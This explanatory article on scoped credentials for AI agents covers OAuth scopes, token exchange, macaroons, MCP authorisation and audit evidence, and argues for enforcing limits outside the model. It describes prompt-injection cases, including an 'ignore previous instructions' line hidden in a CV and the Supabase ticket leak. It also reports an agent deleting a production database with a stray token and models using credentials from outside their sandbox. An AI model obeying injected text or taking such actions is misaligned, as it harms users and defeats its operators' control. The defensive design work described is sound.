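# Scoped credentials for AI agents and the evidence that they hold for every input

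## What a scoped credential is and what "holds for every input" means

An AI agent is a language model and the program that runs it, which together carry out tasks by calling software tools. To read a mailbox, query a database or start a server on another system, the agent must present a credential, which is a token, key or role that the system accepts as authority to act. A scoped credential permits only certain operations on certain resources, and these permissions are its scope. A component outside the language model checks each request against the scope, so the limit can hold no matter what text the model reads or writes.

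Scoped credentials follow a security principle older than language models, least privilege, under which a program gets only the permissions its task needs. An ordinary program follows its code, but nobody can list in advance what a language model will do with a given email. Operators who want to promise a customer or an auditor that some harm cannot happen through the agent therefore point to the credential instead of the model. The promise covers every input the agent could receive, which is far more than anyone can test. Whether to believe it depends on a few facts about the software around the model.

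### How an agent acts, and how others can steer it

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2026) describes an agentic architecture as one that takes in instructions, uses them to fetch further context, processes the results, may take an action and returns a response. Within one task, a program and a model usually exchange text many times. In each round, the program assembles the input, which is all the text that reaches the model: the operator's instructions, the user's request, and any documents, web pages or results of earlier tool calls. The model replies with more text. If that text is a tool call, such as a request to read ticket 4127, the program sends the request to the relevant service with a credential, often an OAuth access token. The program then includes the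 service's reply in the next input.

The model only writes text. Ordinary software must always act on that text before it has any effect on the world, and that software can refuse. The component that allows or refuses each request is the enforcement point, and the written rules it applies are the policy. The enforcement point may be inside the service or in a gateway that the operator routes the agent's calls through.

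Part of an agent's input may come from strangers. Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview, and the model may do so.

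The title compares prompt injection with an older attack, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent that attack completely by sending the command and the user's data separately, as a parameterised query. The database then never treats the data as a command, "regardless of the input". No such remedy exists inside a language model, because it predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far and has no inherent distinction between instructions and data. David C thinks prompt injection will probably never be fully cured, and advises designers to rely on deterministic safeguards outside the model. The post suggests assuming the worst case, that an attacker who can inject text has direct access to the agent's tools.

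### A written rule and a refused request

The easiest way to restrain an agent is to write an instruction into its prompt, such as "never delete records". This often works, but the instruction reaches the model through the same channel as an attacker's text, and the model weighs both in the same process. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) argue in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* that this is a weakness because the model that reads the untrusted text is also expected to enforce its own limits, so an injection that hijacks the model also disables the enforcement. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) makes the same point about access decisions, since a hijacked model that controls access will grant it.

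*Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), from the database company Supabase, describes how its engineers wrapped query results in warnings not to follow embedded commands, tested the warnings on weaker, more easily fooled models, and experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. A written rule can also fail without an attacker. According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, a coding agent at the software company PocketOS was under a rule against unrequested destructive commands in git, a version-control tool, but still deleted the production database with a token it had found in an unrelated file.

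Now suppose the operator gives the agent a token without permission to delete. The model may still write the delete call and the program may still send it. The database looks up what the token permits, finds no delete permission and returns an error. The lookup does not depend on how the attacker persuaded the model.

Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, distinguishes compromise from harmful execution. Compromise occurs when the model selects a request outside the authority of its task, and harmful execution occurs when the service also carries that request out. A policy can change whether harmful execution occurs without changing whether the model is compromised. Hagverdiyev ran five small models through 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments, with malicious text planted in what they read. He recorded the request each model made next and submitted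 that same request under different credentials. The models selected 2,054 requests outside their task. The service carried out 1,649 of these under a broad token and none under tokens limited by action and resource. The other 405 failed even with the broad token, so Hagverdiyev rightly doesn't credit scoping for stopping them.

### The support agent

For example, a company might run a help desk for many customer companies and keep all their tickets in one database. For one customer, company A, it runs an agent that reads A's tickets and drafts replies, which a staff member checks before sending. The agent must never read another company's tickets, read billing records or delete anything. Anyone who can write to A's help desk can add text to the model's input, so the operator has to assume that some of that text will contain prompt injections.

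The operator issues a credential that lets the model read company A's tickets and save drafts on them. Suppose a ticket contains a hidden instruction to fetch company B's latest tickets and paste them into the reply. The model may comply and write the call, but the database refuses it because the credential doesn't cover B's tickets. The attack wastes a little computing time and perhaps spoils a draft.

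A similar agent with a broader credential fares much worse. Willison (2025) describes a demonstration by the company General Analysis in which a developer asks Cursor, a coding assistant, to list the latest support tickets. The assistant accesses the Supabase database through a role named service_role, which bypasses row-level security, the database's rules about which rows each user may see. One ticket contains an attacker's instructions. The model follows them, reads private data and writes it into a field that the attacker can see. Supabase knew of no customer who had suffered such a leak, and pointed out that row-level security had stayed in force throughout. This was true, but it did not prevent the leak because the role could bypass those rules. *AgentCap* (2026) states the general problem: agents often hold credentials that stay valid for a whole session, so an injection can succeed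 without getting past any authorisation check.

Supabase also offers a read-only mode. That mode would stop the support agent from deleting anything, but it would also block the drafts and leave every company's tickets readable. A useful scope has to specify both the allowed operations and the resources they apply to.

### The claim and the five conditions

The operator's promise is easier to examine in symbols. A request consists of an operation, a resource and any arguments. Let F be the forbidden set: the requests that, the operator claims, no system will ever carry out for the agent. For the support agent, F contains every read of a ticket outside company A, every read of a billing record and every deletion. Let c be the agent's credential and Perm(c) the set of requests that c permits. For an input x, let Done(x) be the set of requests that systems carry out for the agent when it runs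 on x. The claim is that

for every input x, Done(x) ∩ F = ∅.

Five conditions together are enough to establish it.

1. The agent can use no credential but c.
2. Every request the agent makes passes the enforcement point.
3. Perm(c) and F do not overlap.
4. The enforcement point allows only requests in Perm(c).
5. Conditions 1 to 4 stay true throughout the period that the claim covers.

For any input x, any request r that some system carries out for the agent at any moment in the period must have passed the enforcement point, because the agent has no route around it. The request arrived there under c, because the agent can use no other credential. The enforcement point allows only what c permits, so r belongs to Perm(c). Perm(c) and F share no members, so r is not in F. These steps don't depend on the choice of x, r or moment, so the result holds for all of them.

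The input x does not appear in any of the five conditions. The model's behaviour determines which requests the agent attempts, but the derivation makes no assumptions about those requests. The argument would still hold if an operator swapped in a weaker model or let the attacker type the tool calls by hand. For the same reason, the claim can extend to injections that nobody has invented yet.

Researchers have proved theorems of the same form for particular designs. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) shows that, for any finite sequence of actions an adversarial model might generate, every state the system reaches satisfies a fixed set of safety rules. The proof is by induction. The starting state satisfies the rules, and at each step the monitor either blocks the action, which leaves the state unchanged, or allows an action that a solver has found consistent with the rules. The theorem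 assumes complete mediation, which means that every action goes through the monitor. This is its version of the condition that no route leads around the check.

A stronger claim can depend on how the model behaves. In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) asks what an attacker can learn about the user's data from an agent, which is harder to settle than which requests a service carries out. In one machine-checked theorem, a monitor withdraws every tool an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text, and never restores them. The attacker then learns no more than from an agent that ignores injections. The theorem covers a wide class of model behaviours, but it requires that each injection amount to a single call and that the model obey on a schedule fixed in advance. It therefore doesn't cover a model that looks at a secret and then decides whether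 to obey. Dongol also lists seven assumptions about the deployment, including complete mediation. Several of the others have no counterpart among the five conditions because they concern what the attacker can observe, for instance that a refused request has no visible effect. The claim about F needs neither these assumptions about observation nor the limits on model behaviour, because it covers only which requests go through, not what an attacker might do with the permitted ones.

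### What the conditions demand in practice

The condition that the agent can use no credential but c has to be true whatever the model writes. If the agent could open a file containing a second token, whether it uses that token depends on what the model decides. That decision depends on the input x, so the argument depends on x again.

Models do use credentials they come across. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's results from more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. That is a large improvement within one family of models, but a low rate doesn't establish that a model will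 never do this. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) recommends keeping reusable credentials out of everything the agent can see. One way to do so is to use a credential broker, which attaches the real credential to approved requests.

Routes around the check can be just as easy to overlook. Suppose the support agent's drafting tool fills in the customer's payment status by querying the billing table under the tool's own account. The agent's token has no access to billing, but the tool has read billing data on the agent's behalf. Dongol gives a more direct example, in which an agent runs a browser outside the monitor's control.

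The condition that Perm(c) and F do not overlap covers only what the operator wrote down, and the enforcement point cannot add what the operator forgot. Millstone and colleagues describe an agent that should summarise the issues of one engineering project but holds a credential for many. The service accepts reads from any of those projects as valid, although the job involves only one. Their system can narrow the grant, but a person still has to choose the right limit. Booth and colleagues ask how anyone can establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions are not fully predictable when it is deployed, and nobody has a general answer. The claim about F, however, requires less than least privilege. Perm(c) may contain permissions the agent never needs, as long as none of them is in F, and an operator can usually specify forbidden actions without predicting everything the agent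 will do.

The enforcement point must also enforce the policy correctly. If a check reads the company named in a request but ignores who owns the ticket, a request for "company A, ticket 9001" would pass even if ticket 9001 belonged to company B. Microsoft warns of a related gap between systems in its guidance on agent permissions. It advises that every downstream service recheck roles and scope on each call, because an integration that relies on earlier validation becomes the weakest point.

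The other conditions can stop holding over time without anyone noticing. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad read-only role, later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and grants more access than intended because redesigning the role would take longer. Perm(c) can also grow when nobody changes the credential. If a clerk files one of company B's tickets under company A, the token for company A's tickets now covers that ticket too. The agent might also widen its own permissions if Perm(c) includes the power to edit roles or issue tokens, so a careful operator includes such requests in F from the start.

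### Universal and statistical claims

The claim "the agent refused 99.9% of injection attempts" differs from a guarantee for every input because it describes only how often a model refused on a sample of inputs. It gives less assurance as attempts accumulate. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability 0.001, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and about a 63% chance in 1,000.

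Real attempts are not independent. VentureBeat reports results from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, now an older model. On a system with a graphical interface and no added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the breach rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Independent attempts at 17.8% would have reached that level by about the eighth. Presumably some set-ups were breached quickly and others only after many attempts. With safeguards, the rate at 200 attempts was 57.1%, so a patient attacker would still expect to get in.

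Newer models do far better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of zero for Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, and 2.0% after 15 attempts on a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, assuming the scenarios are a random sample of the attacks the agent will meet. The true rate could be higher because attackers look for attacks that work.

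The same arithmetic applies to experiments on credentials. Hagverdiyev observed no harmful execution under any scoped token, but warns that this doesn't establish certainty about unseen tasks. To get from "none in this sample" to "none ever", we need to know why the service refused and have grounds for thinking the same reason will apply next time. The five conditions describe that reason.

Doubt about whether the credential holds for every input therefore comes from uncertainty about the system and does not grow with the number of attempts. If the conditions hold, the millionth attempt fails for the same reason as the first. But an input that exploits a gap in even one condition may work every time. The claim could still be true by luck if the model never attempts a forbidden request, but it would then depend on the model's behavior again.

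An auditor can be no more confident in the argument than in its weakest condition. Suppose the auditor is certain that Perm(c) and F do not overlap but only 80% confident that no second credential is within the agent's reach. The argument then supports the claim with at most 80% confidence, and further work on the policy cannot raise that limit. Smaller doubts also add up, so an auditor who is 95% confident in each of five conditions may be only 75% confident that all five hold.

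An auditor should therefore ask which condition each piece of evidence supports. A mathematical proof that the policy permits no billing reads supports the separation of Perm(c) from F, but it doesn't show that the running service enforces that policy or that no stray key sits in a configuration file. A search can provide evidence about stray keys, but it doesn't show what the policy permits. A model's resistance to injection affects how many forbidden requests reach the enforcement point, which matters a good deal to an operator who doubts one of the conditions, but even good results on resistance support none of the five.

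## How scoped credentials limit what an agent can reach

An operator can keep Perm(c) from overlapping the forbidden set only if the credential can describe precisely enough what it permits. Some services accept a credential limited to one action on one record for ten minutes, while others offer only a choice between reading everything and changing everything. Programs usually obtain limited credentials through OAuth 2.0, a 2012 standard (RFC 6749) that lets them access a service without receiving the user's password.

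### One request, from token to ticket

Suppose the support agent starts work on a new message on company A's ticket 4127. The agent's program first has to prove which agent it is. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which the platform gives the program a short-lived credential tied to a cryptographic key. The program uses that credential to authenticate to an authorisation server, which issues tokens.

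The authorisation server then decides what to grant. If the agent acts on its own authority, the server applies rules that an administrator wrote in advance. If it acts for a user, the user logs in through a browser and approves the access. The support agent acts on its own authority, and the contents of its token might look like this, slightly simplified:

```json
{
  "iss": "helpdesk-login",
  "client_id": "support-agent-a",
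  "sub": "support-agent-a",
  "aud": "ticket-system",
  "scope": "tickets:read drafts:write",
  "company": "A",
  "iat": 1796461200,
  "exp": 1796462100
}
```

The token's fields identify the issuer, the agent, the party whose authority the agent uses (here, the agent itself), and the service that should accept the token. They also list the permitted operations, the customer company, and the issue and expiry times, which are 15 minutes apart. The authorisation server signs the whole token, so changing any field invalidates the signature.

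The model writes a request to read ticket 4127, and the agent's program adds the token to it. The ticket system checks the token's signature and expiry time, confirms that the token is meant for it, and looks for `tickets:read` in the scope. It then has to look up who owns ticket 4127 and compare the owner with the `company` field. The ticket system's developers have to write the code for that comparison because OAuth doesn't supply it.

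If every check passes, the ticket system returns the ticket. Otherwise it returns an error, which the program passes to the model as text. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of a standard for connecting agents to tools, prescribes error code 401 for a missing or invalid token and 403 for insufficient permission. An attempted deletion might produce this:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
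WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
                         scope="tickets:delete"
```

### Naming the operations and the resources

An OAuth scope is a short string, such as `tickets:read`. Each service defines its own strings and what they mean, because RFC 6749 does not, and the client sends a list of the ones it wants. The list `tickets:read drafts:write` doesn't identify company A, so the sample token needs a separate field for that.

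Rich authorization requests, which RFC 9396 standardised in 2023, replace the strings with structured descriptions. The support agent's program could ask for the following:

```json
[
  { "type": "helpdesk_ticket",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "identifier": "company-a" },
  { "type": "helpdesk_ticket",
    "actions": ["save_draft"],
    "identifier": "company-a/4127" }
]
```

This would let the agent read all of company A's tickets but save a draft on only one. It takes two objects because every action in an object applies to everything the object names. A single object with both actions and the identifier `company-a` would allow drafts on every ticket. The authorisation server must reject any `type` it doesn't recognise, so the format is useful only where developers have built support for it.

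Cloud platforms can be just as precise. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), a program can assume a role, whose policy lists permitted operations and resources, and receive temporary keys. Whoever requests the keys can attach a session policy that applies to those keys alone. If the help desk stores ticket attachments on AWS, the software that launches the support agent might attach this one:

```json
{
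  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "s3:GetObject",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::helpdesk-files/company-a/*"
  }]
}
```

A session policy grants nothing by itself. The keys work for a request only if the role's policy and the session policy both allow it. An administrator can also put a permission boundary on the role, which caps what the role's policy can grant. Let R, B and S be the sets of requests that the role's policy, the boundary and the session policy allow. Then, in the ordinary case,

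Perm(c) = R ∩ B ∩ S.

The operator can keep a forbidden request out of Perm(c) by leaving it out of any one of these sets. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends placing broad limits on the role and its boundary, and limits for a particular operation in the session policy. The boundary matters most when an agent can edit policies, because rewriting the role's policy can't give the agent permissions outside B unless it can also remove the boundary.

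The formula has an exception when a policy on a resource, such as a storage bucket, grants access directly to a named session in the same account. A boundary or session policy then limits that grant only if it explicitly denies the access. An auditor who reads only the role's policies would miss this grant. The operator must also stop the agent from requesting keys for the role itself, since the agent could leave out the session policy and receive R ∩ B.

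### Where a token works, for whom and for how long

The `aud` field restricts a token to one audience, the service that should accept it. Without it, a token with the scope `read` might work at every service that trusts the same authorisation server, and Perm(c) would include reads that the operator never considered.

An ordinary OAuth token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who has a copy. A technique from 2023 called DPoP (demonstrating proof of possession) ties the token to its holder. The client generates a pair of keys, and the authorisation server writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token:

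```json
"cnf": { "jkt": "0ZcOCORZNYy-DWpqq30jZyJGHTN0d2HglBV3uiguA4I" }
```

With each request, the client must send a short proof signed with the private key. In *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal on Cloudflare's blog, Silverlock points out that this proof covers the request's method and address but not its body, query parameters or tool arguments. The program that approves a request must therefore send exactly the request it approved.

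Binding a credential to a key does little against prompt injection, because a hijacked agent's program will sign the requests the model generates. It does help prevent the agent from using any credential other than c. A service that required proof of possession of a key stored elsewhere would have rejected the stray token that the coding agent at PocketOS used.

Short lifetimes also protect mainly against lost and forgotten tokens. AWS recommends sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. A short lifetime does not shrink Perm(c) while the token is valid, and an injected instruction may need only a few seconds. If the agent holds a refresh token, a longer-lived secret that its program exchanges for new access tokens, its access lasts as long as the refresh token does.

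An operator can end access early by revoking the token through the procedure in RFC 7009. How soon this takes effect depends on the service. Some services check each token with the authorisation server, so they can refuse a revoked one on the next request. Others verify only the signature and expiry time, so they may keep accepting a 15-minute token for up to 15 minutes after it is revoked.

### Passing on less than the agent has

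Suppose ticket 4127 is in Portuguese, and the support agent calls a translation agent to translate it. The translation agent needs to read only that ticket. If the support agent forwards its own token, the translation agent can read all of company A's tickets and save drafts. An attacker can then do the same if the translation agent follows instructions in the attacker's text.

Token exchange, in RFC 8693, offers an alternative. The support agent's program sends its token to the authorisation server and requests a replacement for a particular audience and scope. The translator might receive this:

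```json
{
  "sub": "support-agent-a",
  "act": { "sub": "translation-agent" },
  "aud": "ticket-system",
  "scope": "tickets:read",
  "ticket": "4127",
  "exp": 1796461500
}
```

The `act` field names the agent using the token, and `sub` names the party whose authority it uses. If the translator delegated in turn, the next token's `act` field would contain another `act`. The nested names only record who passed the task on, and under RFC 8693, services must ignore earlier actors when deciding on access. The standard doesn't guarantee that the replacement token is narrower than the original. As Silverlock notes, the authorisation server's policy determines what the server issues, so an auditor needs to see that policy as well as the sample token.

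Macaroons, which researchers mostly at Google introduced in 2014, let the holder narrow a token without contacting any server. A macaroon is an identifier followed by a list of restrictions, or caveats, and a signature:

```text
identifier: support-agent-a
caveat 1:   company = A
caveat 2:   ticket = 4127
caveat 3:   operation = read
signature:  s3
```

The ticket system holds a secret key K and computes the initial signature with a keyed hash function, H, whose output nobody can feasibly compute without the key:

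s0 = H(K, identifier).

To add a caveat, the holder uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

s1 = H(s0, caveat 1), s2 = H(s1, caveat 2), s3 = H(s2, caveat 3).

The support agent's program adds the last two caveats and gives the translator the macaroon with s3 only. To remove caveat 3, the translator would need s2, which it cannot work out from s3. The ticket system recomputes the chain from K and accepts the macaroon if the signature matches and every caveat is true of the request. Anyone holding the macaroon can narrow it, but widening it requires an earlier signature. The support agent's program must therefore keep the wider macaroon where the translator cannot access it.

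Later designs such as Biscuit replace the shared key with public-key signatures, so a service can check tokens without holding the secret needed to create them.

Narrowing at every hop extends the guarantee to the whole chain. If c₀ is the support agent's credential and each later agent receives a narrower one, then

Perm(c₀) ⊇ Perm(c₁) ⊇ Perm(c₂) ⊇ …

If Perm(c₀), the set of requests the first credential permits, contains no forbidden request, then neither does the set for any later credential in the chain. An auditor could therefore check c₀ and the rule for narrowing permissions without examining every agent that might join the chain.

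This reasoning fails if the translator also has a credential of its own. If the translation agent serves every customer under a standing account, an injected instruction in company A's ticket could make the support agent ask it for company B's ticket. The translator would carry out the request under its standing account, even though every token in the chain was narrow. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. The remedy is to permit only what the caller and the called agent may both do. Silverlock's design limits each task to what an approved template, the initiating user's authority and the agent service's authority all allow, subject to further rules from the data's owners.

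The same problem arises with tools, such as the drafting tool that queries the billing table under its own account. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that a tool exchange the token it received for a new one before calling another service. If the new token carried no billing permission, the query would then fail. They also recommend transaction tokens within a service made of many small programs. Each of these tokens is valid for one transaction with fixed details, so someone who finds one in a log cannot reuse it with a larger payment amount.

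Agents that serve several people at once are harder to limit. Silverlock describes an agent that answers Alice using revenue data that Bob may not see, then gets a question from Bob. Withholding everything that either person may not see would be safe but would make the agent much less useful. According to Silverlock, no widely deployed system is known to solve this problem from retrieval through to the answer.

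### Where the secret sits

An operator can put the actual token or key in the model's context, in the environment where the agent's program runs, or with a credential broker.

A secret in the model's context supports none of the five conditions. The model can copy it into a reply or a log, and an attacker can write text that asks the model for it. Anyone who obtains the secret can use it without the agent, though only within its scope. Kasselman and colleagues forbid placing in the context either the agent's own credentials or those its tools need.

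A secret stored in an environment variable or a configuration file stays out of the model's input unless a tool reads it. This can be enough for the support agent, which can only read tickets and save drafts, so the condition that it can use no credential but c may well hold. But an agent that can run commands can print its environment variables and use any keys it finds there. The Model Context Protocol still directs tool servers that communicate over standard input and output, as servers on a user's own machine commonly do, to take their credentials from the environment.

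A credential broker keeps the secret from the model and the agent's program, which helps ensure that the agent can use no other credential. It also helps close routes around the check. If the ticket system accepts only a credential that the broker holds, a direct call from the agent fails. Credentials are revoked and replaced in one place, which makes it easier to keep the conditions true. Bu, in *Review of draft-klrc-aiagent-auth (editor's copy)*, similarly argues for separating the part of an agent that uses credentials from the part that plans, because prompt injection may confuse the planner while the other part still applies its own policy.

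A broker limits what an agent can reach only if the broker's policy restricts it. If the broker approves every request, a hijacked agent can use the credential fully without ever seeing it. The broker also enforces the policy and usually has access to many secrets, so an error in its code can be worse than the leak of one token.

### Whose authority, and for how long

Many agents log in with a user's credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta's AI Shopping Agent Reveals* describes a dispute over Muse, a Meta shopping agent that Amazon blocked from buying on its site. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself as an agent and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta replied that the model never reads the storage that holds them. Even if that is true, a session opened with a customer's password normally permits whatever the customer can do, and the shop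 can't tell the customer's purchases from the agent's.

If the support agent borrowed the login of the staff member who checks its drafts, it could probably open company B's tickets and perhaps the billing records too, since that person is likely to work for many customer companies. @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese account of an August 2026 post by the US standards institute NIST, reports the same concern about agents that run on a user's computer with all of the user's permissions. NIST's ten design tenets of October 2026, summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, call for each agent to have its own identity, separate from those of the people it works for.

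Giving an agent its own identity makes it easier to restrict and switch off, but does not in itself restrict it. An agent's service account may well have more access than the user who gives it orders. OAuth can identify both parties. Kasselman and colleagues put the agent in `client_id` and the user in `sub`, and require services to consider both. The service can then refuse any action that either the agent or the user is not allowed to take. Microsoft says teams consistently fail to say clearly whether an agent acts under its own identity, a user's, or some mixture. An auditor needs that answer early, because nobody can compute Perm(c) without knowing what c is.

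The grant can also be standing or issued for one task. Microsoft advises keeping the agent's identity stable and putting time limits on its permissions. A standing grant lets the support agent read any of company A's tickets at any time, while a grant for one task might let it read only ticket 4127 for ten minutes. The claim about F is true in both cases because neither grant includes company B's tickets. But the narrower grant also prevents an injection in ticket 4127 from exposing the rest of company A's correspondence.

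If each task gets its own grant and the model chooses which permissions to request after reading a ticket, the attacker's text can influence c itself, and the guarantee then depends on the input. Silverlock avoids this by having a person approve a template for each kind of task beforehand. The agent can request less than the template allows, but not more.

In the same design, permissions can shrink during a task but never grow. Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers and posts a summary to a finance channel. When the report arrives, the program withholds it from the model until every enforcement point has removed access to the processor and to vendor support. The agent then reads a ledger containing an injected instruction to send the account history to the processor's support desk. The agent tries to do so, but the request fails, even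 though the original grant allowed it. A rule this broad also blocks legitimate work. If the agent needs vendor support after reading the report, someone has to authorise a new task.

### The rules for tool servers and the IETF draft

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines how an agent's program, the client, calls tools on an MCP server. Its revision of 28 July 2026 leaves authorisation optional, so an agent can use MCP without anything checking its requests. Servers that support authorisation over HTTP should follow rules based on OAuth 2.1, a draft that consolidates the OAuth standard. Clients must name the intended server when they request a token. Servers must check that tokens are meant for them, reject any that aren't, and not pass tokens on.

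*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) describes the July revision as mostly clarifying established OAuth practice. For example, clients must now check the issuer's name when an authorisation response includes it, and credentials from one authorisation server remain bound to that server. These changes make it harder for a malicious server to obtain or misuse a token meant for another server, but they don't determine what a token permits. Silverlock notes that MCP's authorisation layer has no policy for individual tools or their arguments, so the tool server or the agent's program has to supply one.

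Under MCP, a server that refuses a request because the token's scope is insufficient should list the scopes that the request needs. A client acting for a user should then try to obtain a new token with those scopes added to the ones it requested before. MCP calls this step-up authorisation. It matters for any guarantee meant to hold for every input, because an attacker's text could start a process that widens the credential. For example, if the text leads the model to attempt a deletion, the server lists `tickets:delete` as a required scope and the client requests a token that includes it.

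Whether the request succeeds depends on the authorisation server and perhaps on a user's approval. @IT reports NIST's warning that people who receive many approval requests begin to approve them by reflex. The relevant Perm(c) is therefore everything the agent could obtain by request, including permissions a user might approve by reflex. An operator can restore a fixed limit by configuring the authorisation server never to issue `tickets:delete` to this agent.

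The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes OAuth and many other internet standards, is working on broader guidance. Kasselman and colleagues, from companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, published the third revision of their draft on 6 July 2026. The IETF's working group on workload identity, WIMSE, has since adopted the draft and replaced it with draft-ietf-wimse-aims, which is still a draft, so no product can yet claim to conform to a finished standard.

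The framework describes an identity management system for agents, abbreviated AIMS. The July text treats an agent as a workload, meaning a running program that needs an identity, and combines existing standards instead of inventing a protocol. Each agent gets exactly one identifier and short-lived credentials. The text rejects fixed API keys because they are usually long-lived, hard to replace and not tied to any identity. A confirmation click in the agent's own interface counts as authorisation only if the authorisation server issues a matching grant. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) adapts the framework to platforms that run many agents for each customer, and gives every agent an identifier that the platform never reassigns.

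The July text also leaves a large gap because it relies on someone to translate the agent's mission, usually a few sentences of ordinary language, into a list of permissions, but places the method outside its scope. An operator could follow the whole framework and still issue the support agent a token for every company's tickets.

### When a service offers only coarse scopes

In practice, many services can't express such fine limits. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, describes a mismatch between the fine-grained control people expect over agents and the access systems in use. According to Biometric Update, NIST also acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet its tenets. For example, the ticket system might offer only `read` and `write`, each covering every customer. The support agent needs both, so any token that lets it work also lets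 it read company B's tickets.

The cleanest solution is to divide the data. If each customer has a separate account or database, a coarse token for company A's account reaches only company A's tickets, and the service itself enforces the boundary. This takes administrative work, and some products charge for each account.

Alternatively, the operator can leave the coarse token with a broker or gateway, such as Amazon's AgentCore Gateway, and write the finer policy there. The agent's access to the ticket system is then limited to what the gateway allows, provided the agent can't obtain the coarse token or reach the system another way. The gateway must also interpret each request exactly as the ticket system does. If staff have merged ticket 4127 into one of company B's tickets and the ticket system follows the link, a gateway that checks only the ticket number will let the agent read company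 B's data.

Narrow tools make such mistakes less likely because they leave the model fewer choices. The program can replace a general tool for editing tickets with one that saves text as a draft on the current ticket, and ordinary code sets the ticket number. Silverlock's finance agent has a similar tool for its summary. The model can supply only the identifier of a stored result, and that result has a fixed format without free text, so the model has no field where it could write stolen data.

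For an agent that only reads, the operator can copy company A's tickets to a separate store every hour and give the agent a credential for the copy. The agent works from slightly old data but has no access to the ticket system. If none of these measures is practical, the operator can run the agent with the coarse token, but can't claim that the agent will never read company B's tickets.

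## What auditors count as evidence that a control works

Company B never uses the support agent, but it depends on the agent's credential to keep its tickets out of company A's drafts. Since B can't inspect the operator's tokens or code, it will usually ask for an auditor's report. Auditors call any measure that prevents or detects an unwanted event a control, so the credential and the ticket system's check together form one. Much of audit practice developed around controls that people carry out, such as a manager's approval of each new account. Auditors sample the approvals because people sometimes skip a step. A sample is much weaker support for a claim about every input, though audit standards partly address this for controls that run as software.

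### From a written control to an opinion

An auditor judges a control against criteria. In a SOC 2 audit, which companies that handle other companies' data commonly commission, an independent accountant applies the Trust Services Criteria of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. One criterion asks a company to grant, change and remove access according to roles, with least privilege in mind. That is too general to test, so the operator writes a specific control to meet it, perhaps this one:

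> The support agent's credential permits only reading company A's tickets and saving drafts on them. The ticket system refuses any other request made with this credential.

An auditor's opinion covers the forbidden set only if the written controls cover it. If the operator had written only "agents receive least-privilege access", the auditor might have approved the control without considering billing records.

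Auditors first consider design effectiveness, which is whether the control would meet its objective if it worked as designed. A read-only token for the whole ticket system would fail this test because, even when it worked as designed, it would let an agent acting for one company read another company's tickets. Auditors then consider operating effectiveness, which is whether the control worked as designed during the audit period. If the design requires the ticket system to check that the token's company owns the ticket, but the developers left out that check, the control is designed effectively but does not operate effectively.

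*AS 2201*, the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board's standard for audits of controls over financial reporting, separates deficiencies in the same way. It also says that an auditor who finds no errors in the accounts may not infer that a control works, and must test the control directly. By the same reasoning, a year without a leaked ticket is weak evidence that the ticket system's check works, since perhaps nobody attacked it.

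When a test result differs from what the control requires, the auditor records an exception. Suppose the auditor samples 25 changes to agents' permissions and finds one that no manager approved. The auditor will ask why, may test more changes, and may still conclude that the approvals worked well enough. But that one change might have given the support agent access to every company's tickets for an afternoon. The argument from the five conditions would then fail for that afternoon, even if managers had carefully reviewed the other 24 changes. An exception in an automated check is more serious, because the code will presumably make the same mistake whenever the same circumstances occur.

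At the end, the auditor gives an opinion. An unqualified opinion means that the controls met the criteria in all material respects, a qualified opinion means that they did except for a stated problem, and an adverse opinion means that they did not. An auditor who could not get enough evidence disclaims an opinion. A report with an unqualified opinion can still list exceptions, so company B should read the test results too.

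### One date or a whole period

A SOC 2 Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion on whether, as of a single date, the operator described its system fairly and designed its controls suitably. A Type 2 report covers a period, commonly three to twelve months. It adds an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively during that period, and it includes the auditor's tests and their results.

For the support agent, a Type 1 report could support the claim that the design limited the credential to company A on 1 March. It wouldn't show that the ticket system had ever refused a request, or that the credential still had the same scope on 2 March. The PCAOB likewise holds that, in financial audits, a supplier's report without tests of the controls provides no evidence of operating effectiveness.

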